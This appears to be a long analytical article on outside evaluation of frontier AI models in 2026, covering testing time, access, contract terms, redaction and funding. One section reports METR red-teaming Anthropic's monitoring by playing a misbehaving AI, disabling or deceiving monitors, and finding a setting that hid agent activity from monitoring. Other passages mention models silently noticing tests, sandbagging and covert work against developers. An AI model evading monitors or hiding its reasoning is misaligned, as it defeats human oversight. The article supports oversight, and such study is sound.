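- any tool the developer has built to make a model treat a test as real
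- the same access for outside evaluators as for the developer's own, unless the developer can show that they don't need it

Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, since it specialises in testing for deception and deeper access would let it do more. Equal access is still the easiest of the three requests to defend. If a developer's own staff needed a tool to trust their results, an outsider checking those results probably needs it too, and the developer has already built it. The case for giving every evaluator access to activations is weaker, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge may not need them.

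### Testing time

Developers decide how long testing lasts, often with a release date in mind. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicator lists the longest continuous period and the deepest access that each company gave any outside evaluator.

| Developer and model | Longest testing time | Deepest access to the model | Outside tests finished before wide use inside the company? |
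|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given; Charnock and colleagues report a week or less | Queries to an early copy | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Queries with safety filters off | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Yes |
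| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Yes |

The indicator mentions no outside testing of the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of the rest of its information comes from the companies' own survey answers. Because the times are maximums, other evaluators of the same model may have had much less. Only xAI clearly exceeded 20 business days, but it did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them how they used the time.

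By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, every kind of access in the table is black-box, because evaluators can only query the model, even when it has no filters or safety training. These records are a year old, and by September 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI wanted outside testers of its safeguards to have grey-box access.

OpenAI seems to have given testers more time in the past. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and a few days for later models. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, so short tests have continued.

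Charnock and colleagues think that an evaluator with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. In July 2025, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that other protections made the weaknesses harmless, and only further analysis showed that an attacker could use them. If CAISI had stopped before that analysis, it would have reported a much smaller problem.

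A limited computing budget, like limited time, can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. In one of the British institute's tests of hacking ability, letting models process and write ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%. OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at the largest budget, and recommends that evaluators describe such results as a lower bound.

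A longer evaluation can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much during it that the evaluator ends up testing a version the developer never releases.

### The draft, the fix and the system card

Evaluators often show the developer their findings before publication. The developer can then catch mistakes, such as a test that failed for technical reasons. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic received summaries of initial findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared them with its own investigations. A developer may also argue for milder wording, and how well an evaluator can resist depends on its contract.

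The developer alone decides whether and how to fix a problem. OpenAI expects to have time to do so before findings are published, which is sensible when a published weakness would help attackers. But if a report appears after the fix, readers may learn little about how vulnerable the model was while the company's staff were already using it.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* attributes "concrete improvements" in the company's systems to work by two government evaluators, CAISI and the British institute. The Belfer Center's count of undocumented responses suggests that developers rarely give such credit publicly. The only account of these improvements comes from OpenAI.

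The developer also writes the system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it checks its summaries with evaluators for factual accuracy but has the final say on what the card includes. Anthropic wrote its own summary of what outsiders found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind went further with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its staff collected the outsiders' data and analyses, rated how serious the harms were and wrote the reports, without naming the evaluators. Outside readers can't compare those ratings with what the evaluators thought, though the ratings may well be fair. METR, by contrast, published its full report on GPT-5, so readers could check OpenAI's summary against it.

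### Two reviews of monitoring systems

Developers monitor the AI agents they use internally to catch harmful behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outsiders try to defeat their monitoring systems, and both companies made changes afterwards.

In an exercise that METR reported in March, one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitors by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. He had substantial access to internal systems, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions. He disabled or deceived the existing monitors with modest effort, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by the time METR published its account. METR did not think any of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model.

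The researcher succeeded, but METR concluded that models of the time would find it very hard to do what he had done. Anthropic's monitors were not watching his private notes and brainstorming, and METR believes they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been. By contrast, a current model does much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read. The conclusion holds only while models plan in writing and the writing reflects what they are doing. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview sometimes noticed tests without mentioning them is a reason to keep checking this, although silently noticing a test is much easier than silently planning a long deception.

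METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the summer pilot at OpenAI. According to CNA, both researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

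OpenAI's patches had not been verified when the summary came out in October. The evaluators had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so even if the patches worked perfectly, the expanded system could have new weaknesses.

Neither exercise gives the public much basis for judging how good the monitoring is now. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another monitoring assessment by METR, according to text Mowshowitz quotes. METR could use that assessment to test the patches if the final agreement allows it.

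### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

Developers influence evaluators too, most directly by telling them how to test. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least one test through Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of each model. In return for access, it expects evaluators to report what the test was meant to show, which safeguards were on and how much computing power the test used. It also expects them to explain how they checked for distortions, including refusals, faulty questions, answers the model had seen in training and deliberate underperformance.

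Much of this advice is good. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work, so an outsider with a simpler harness would have underestimated it. A developer that wanted its models to look safe would have reason to keep quiet about this, because stronger testing tends to make a model look more dangerous. It also makes the model look more capable, which is good for sales. The Codex test is a minimum, and evaluators can add their own.

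The priorities and principles that OpenAI published in September go further, because they address what evaluators should examine as well as how. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four areas:

- safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately
- the most important safeguards
- dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and self-improvement
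- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions

The principles call for clearly agreed requests, competent and independent evaluators, transparent methods, and access proportionate to the task, within legal, security and commercial limits. The company usually judges what those limits require.

A safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research in November was structured this way. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Precise claims make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome finding. But they also mean that six researchers will spend four months looking for failures that someone has already thought of.

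Evaluators are most useful for finding problems the developer has not considered, as OpenAI found when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models. They therefore need some freedom to decide where to look. OpenAI's November agreement with METR preserves part of this freedom. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR won't find problems that arose only in smaller runs, though the largest is a sensible place to start.

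Limits on contact with staff may do more harm. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

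OpenAI's technical advice therefore probably makes evaluations more accurate while reducing independence only a little, and its control over subjects and staff contact reduces independence more. Readers can allow for that control if they know what an evaluator asked for and did not get. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones noticed, that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

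## The contracts between developers and evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated several contracts with evaluators in autumn 2026, and publication was a major point of disagreement. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a story in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have shifted, according to one person familiar with the talks.

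Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

### The agreements of late 2026

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights, plus access close to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in the top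 tier in October. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Two are with Apollo Research and METR. The others are with Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI negotiated different terms with each. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements.

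| Developer and evaluator | Task and length | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices; length not reported | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report; length not reported | Limited | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
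| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; redactions; special rule for what staff say |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in one training run, with a provisional plan for a monitoring review; length not reported | Model copies, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Not reported |
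| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; unedited reasoning; selected tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce controls the text; redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs; length not reported | "Deep access", not defined | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

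This account of the terms relies on the parties' own statements. Anthropic described METR's rights at the company, and METR did not immediately comment when Reuters asked.

### Scope and access

A scope clause limits the evaluation to certain models, systems or questions. The developer avoids exposing unrelated work and knows how much staff time to set aside, but the evaluator can't freely follow unexpected leads. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the evaluation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

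An access clause determines what the evaluator can see within the agreed scope. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The last ground is very broad, since a developer could regard almost anything about how it trains a model as intellectual property. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason.

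A contract that restricts an evaluator's access can keep it from finding flaws like the one METR found at Anthropic in March. Changing a single setting caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

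Time limits can be just as damaging. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they noticed gaps in the data and ended up spending six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a strict two-day contract would have left them with the incomplete set.

METR's access at Anthropic also has limits, but reports differ on what they are. CNA's longer report lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA's shorter report says Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of the architecture from what METR publishes. The difference matters because an evaluator that has seen information can take it into account even if it can't publish it.

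### Who does the work and whom they may question

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest concerns. A company has good reason to vet outsiders before showing them its unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must similarly consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. However, a developer could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic. The risk would be smaller if the developer had to explain each rejection to someone outside its management.

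The Indian Express reported that the developers also considered having employees watch embedded evaluators at work. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying code, but would also learn which problems the evaluator was pursuing. Staff might also tell the evaluator less with a colleague in the room. METR asked for private interviews in its 14 October proposal for evaluations in general.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches Apollo without OpenAI's approval, NPR reported. Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a description by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

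Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from the system's logs, it can report it. If Apollo can't confirm it, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

The attestation rule protects OpenAI from published mistakes and rumours, and one person's recollection is often weak evidence. But some failures leave no written trace, such as a manager telling staff to ignore a warning. In those cases, the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about its misconduct. Anthropic's approach is looser. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

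### Confidentiality, redaction and publication

Confidentiality clauses prohibit evaluators from revealing what they learn. Reuters has seen a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can let the developer block the whole report if "confidential" covers everything that is not already public.

A redaction right is narrower. It lets the developer have information removed from a report, but not stop the report from coming out. It does less harm if the contract lists the permitted grounds and lets the evaluator tell readers what kind of information is missing. The terms have improved on this second point within a year:

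- For its report covering February and March 2026, METR prepared a private report for each of the four participating developers, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.
- In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA.
- In October, Anthropic agreed that METR could publicly dispute its redactions, as long as METR did not reveal the missing information.
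- In November, OpenAI agreed that Apollo and Transluce could explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

OpenAI can't have a passage removed from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. But it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, including the evidence for an unfavourable conclusion. Readers might then learn that Apollo thinks a safeguard is weak without being able to judge whether Apollo is right.

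An evaluator may soften its report even when it has full control of the text. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the changes had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting. A better redaction clause would not have removed that worry, because the developer would still have decided whether to invite them again.

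Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication, to limit its legal and reputational risks. This seems bad for the public, since a developer could wait for the results and leave only if it disliked them. They also suggest, more reasonably, that the contract could require the evaluator to warn the developer, where the law allows, of any court order to hand over material from the evaluation, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. A federal court once ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could similarly demand an AI evaluator's notes.

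### Disputes and later jobs

Escalation clauses specify where an evaluator can take a disagreement. Transluce must first raise disputes about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if that is not enough. This process gives OpenAI a chance to resolve disputes privately and lets Transluce take them to people who do not run the company day to day, though they still belong to OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

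Cooling-off periods restrict where evaluators can work after an evaluation. A developer might want one to stop evaluators from taking its methods to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. Because the field has so few employers, a cooling-off period could considerably limit evaluators' job options, and some good candidates would probably turn down the work. None of the terms that Apollo, Transluce and Anthropic have described includes a cooling-off period.

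The financial precedents that Charnock and colleagues cite mostly discourage examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas a ban on joining a developer's competitors protects trade secrets. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI evaluator could comply with a ban on joining competitors and still take a job at the company they had just assessed.

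Developers also discussed preventing evaluators who work with one developer from working with another at the same time. If such a rule covered whole organisations, METR could not have agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each, though it would need more qualified staff.

### One finding under two contracts

Suppose an evaluator discovers in December that an unreleased model deceives people in a way that the developer's own tests miss.

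At OpenAI, Transluce could discover this deception because it has access to at least one internal-only model and can read the model's unedited reasoning. It could ask for more records to find out how often the deception occurs, and if OpenAI refused, it could report the refusal. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so the public report would leave out the deception without OpenAI having to request a redaction.

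The public would learn what Transluce found in OpenAI's released models and what conditions it worked under. If the released models did well, the report would probably reassure some readers about OpenAI's models in general. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions on non-public information significantly affected its conclusions, but it is unclear whether Transluce could use such a statement to hint at a problem in an unreleased model. Transluce has not said whether it could publish its findings on that model if OpenAI later released it.

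Under its reported terms with Anthropic, METR could publish the finding without permission, and those terms contain no exception for unreleased models. Anthropic could remove a customer's data or a detail of the model's architecture, even if that detail helped explain the deception. METR could tell readers what kind of information Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the removal. The public would learn that the model deceives people and how serious METR thinks this is, although outsiders might not be able to check the explanation. The reported terms set no deadline, so the finding could still come out late.

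How far this works in practice is uncertain. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions in METR's November study went beyond the categories reported in October, but the study began before Amodei's pledge and so may have followed different rules.

A permanent ban on publishing results about an unreleased model goes further than necessary, and it hides problems that may already matter inside the company. OpenAI could reasonably say that such results would reveal its plans to competitors and might be out of date by release, but delaying publication would address most of these concerns.

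### AEF-1 and the seven design questions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the network's launch in San Diego, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. In its final report, Transluce will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of the pilot at OpenAI. This will show readers where the pilot fell short, but AEF-1 can't make OpenAI change the terms.

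Goodfire raises particular concerns about conflicts of interest, which AEF-1 addresses. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work gives the public less independent assurance than a report written for outsiders would.

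In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a separate letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Anthropic, METR has the first two. Transluce controls its text but can't report everything it finds, and SecureBio needs approval to publish anything.

None of the terms the parties have described protects evaluators from retaliation, and a developer can retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for better access while it writes its report on OpenAI.

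Charnock and colleagues offer a more detailed way to compare agreements. They pose seven design questions, list the options for each and recommend an answer.

| Question | Recommendation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | Broad: models, risks, incidents and practices | Mostly alignment, with some monitoring |
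| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees | Close to this, with some exclusions | Selected systems and documents; approved staff where known |
| How long does the work last? | Continuously | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | METR can assess incidents; no trigger reported | One-off first assessments, with a Transluce follow-up planned |
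| What terms apply? | Advance agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed access and publication rights; legal protection not reported | Varies; OpenAI vets Transluce's team |
| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | METR's own assessments; frequency not reported | Two Apollo reports, one from Transluce and some Goodfire findings |
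| Where do serious concerns go? | To the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government | Not reported | To a board committee, for Transluce |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the recommendations on most points than OpenAI's agreement with Transluce. The OpenAI agreement has the better-documented escalation route, but Transluce has a greater need for it because METR can make unwelcome findings public. Charnock and colleagues name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, as somewhere concerns could be raised.

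The recommendations are one research team's judgement, not an agreed standard, and would be demanding to carry out. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified to do this work and that continuous assessments could take staff away from testing models before release. A fixed-length pilot is therefore a sensible start, provided a longer arrangement follows.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

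In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of this. Mother Jones compared the agreements with METR's description of an ideal assessment, in which evaluators could use the code and infrastructure available to an employee studying similar questions. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment.

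OpenAI says that there is no agreed standard, that it plans to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they already have the access they need. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that it has a process for assessors to obtain statements about things they learn informally.

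The critics are right about the November terms, since an employee would not normally need clearance to discuss work with an unapproved colleague. The lack of a standard gives OpenAI a reason to start cautiously, but Anthropic had no standard in October either and gave METR far more access, though it has announced that level of access for no other evaluator. OpenAI could still keep the promise in a later phase, and Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 will give an early indication of whether it intends to.

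### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees feeling safe enough to talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the violations included work involving an unnamed outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

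In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies, the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns with OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

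OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. The company did not say what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

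The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The researchers warned that OpenAI's communication about the case had already chilled open discussion of safety. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information in a case involving an outside evaluator may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing. No one has measured whether this has happened, and the researchers' warning comes from one side of the dispute.

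OpenAI's approval system could reassure employees on the list, who know they have permission to speak, but others have more reason to worry. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell onsite evaluators concerns they have never raised with management. Employees are much less likely to do so if the evaluator has to involve OpenAI first, as Apollo does.

### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer. They can test models already on sale, but only as ordinary customers under the developer's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or generate harmful material, and a safety test may require both.

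*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that such terms discourage honest research. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they run a test or publish the results. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but the paper considers these a poor substitute, partly because they are not independent of the company's interests.

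"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities help decide who qualifies or by offering a proper appeal. The second commitment matters because a suspended account can end a study even without legal action.

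People who want to misuse a model could pretend to be researchers. The proposal limits this danger by tying protection to rules of conduct, so anyone who used a flaw to cause harm would lose that protection. Independent vetting would help because developers would still find it hard to tell the two groups apart during testing.

A safe harbour would not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records, so it could not replace an embedded assessment. But these researchers don't have to submit their reports to the developer, and no one at the company chooses their questions. They have even more freedom with models they can download, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, because they can run tests on their own computers and have no account for the developer to suspend.

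## Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

Evaluators can test a public model from a laptop for little money, but keeping a qualified team inside a developer for months is expensive, and the industry has not settled who should pay for it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model.

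Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and experts told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that this puts independence in doubt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored it only 25% on whether it commits to having outsiders repeat its tests. Developers may still choose the evaluator when the law requires an audit. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 makes large frontier developers retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

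### The funding map

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* links each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outside organisations did the remaining 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

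A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of this outside work. The study found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, though some of that is expected because funders specialise. If one large donor changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose income at once. A few donors' views could also decide which risks get tested. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times.

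The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would miss confidential consulting contracts and evaluations that no system card cites. Evaluators' staff can also hold shares in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, think this is particularly likely because some evaluators hire from AI companies, whose employees often can't sell their shares for years.

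These gaps may hide payments from developers, which would make the outside evaluators less independent than they look, or small donors, which would make their funding less concentrated than it looks. The 68% figure also counts every evaluation equally, whether it took an afternoon or a month, so it doesn't show what share of the total effort came from outside.

### Donations, fees and free computing

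METR relies on donations and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by the conference organiser TED, committed about $17 million to it. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule doesn't fully resolve this concern, because it doesn't exclude investors who aren't executives. But a donor's shares in a developer create a much weaker tie than a fee from that developer would, because the developer can't threaten to withdraw the donation.

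METR receives free computing and early access to models as benefits in kind. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Access probably matters more than a fee would to an organisation whose work depends on seeing unreleased models.

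Other evaluators, including Goodfire, are businesses. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, has raised venture capital. A business can use investors' money to hire quickly, whereas a non-profit has to wait for grants. However, investors expect growth, and there are very few frontier developers to sell to. A non-profit that charges developers has the same small pool of clients, so an evaluator's legal form matters less than how much of its income comes from one client.

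### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

In the largest arrangement so far, the developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

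Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can add evaluators. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, including METR, that would cover their own costs.

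Accenture and Anthropic had already formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, in December 2025. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still have this conflict of interest if someone else paid for the evaluation.

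On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. At a minimum, it asks that an evaluating organisation

- is not owned or governed by a frontier AI company
- has no other significant commercial business with one
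- accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition under any ordinary meaning of "significant". Nothing reported about the agreement suggests that Accenture fails the third. The letter does not rule out an ordinary fee from the developer, and an evaluator could meet all three conditions while depending on one developer for most of its income.

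Accenture's size offers some protection. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so Anthropic's $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that even if Accenture received all of it as fees. Losing that income would barely affect Accenture, but it could matter a great deal to the people who run Faculty or the joint business group.

### Bias without dishonesty

An honest evaluator can still leave the public with too favourable a picture if the developer chose it because it expected leniency. Competent evaluators differ in how they test and in what they consider serious. A developer that has worked with several of them will know which ones tend to raise fewer problems, and it can hire those again without asking anyone to change their findings.

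Fear of losing access can also affect the wording of a report, as METR and Redwood acknowledged about their work on the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator may sincerely believe that a milder report will preserve its access and do more good over time.

An evaluation with a narrow scope can mislead readers even when every sentence in the report is true. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research and said that it did not assess the model's alignment. A reader who learns only that METR evaluated the model could easily miss that limit. Developers can encourage such misreadings because they decide which results to feature in a system card.

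Evaluators' dependence on developers doesn't always make models look safer. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat alarming results about their models' abilities to their own advantage, because results that make a model look dangerous also make it look impressive. He warns that people may get used to such results, or start to suspect evaluators of helping with publicity. Developers gain much less from a finding that their safeguards don't work, so the pressure to be lenient is probably strongest there.

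### When honest reporting pays

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw and can either report it plainly or soften the report. Four quantities determine which choice pays better:

- *C* is the value of the future work it expects from this developer
- *q* is how much a plain report raises the chance of losing that work
- *R* is the value of the reputation it would lose if people found out that it had softened a report
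- *p* is the chance that they find out

An evaluator does better by reporting plainly than by softening its findings when *p* × *R* > *q* × *C*, that is, when the expected loss of reputation from softening exceeds the expected loss of business from honesty.

In an invented example, the developer's future work is worth $10 million to the evaluator, and a plain report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely than a softened one would. The evaluator's reputation brings in $30 million of other work, and there is a 10% chance that anyone discovers a softened report.

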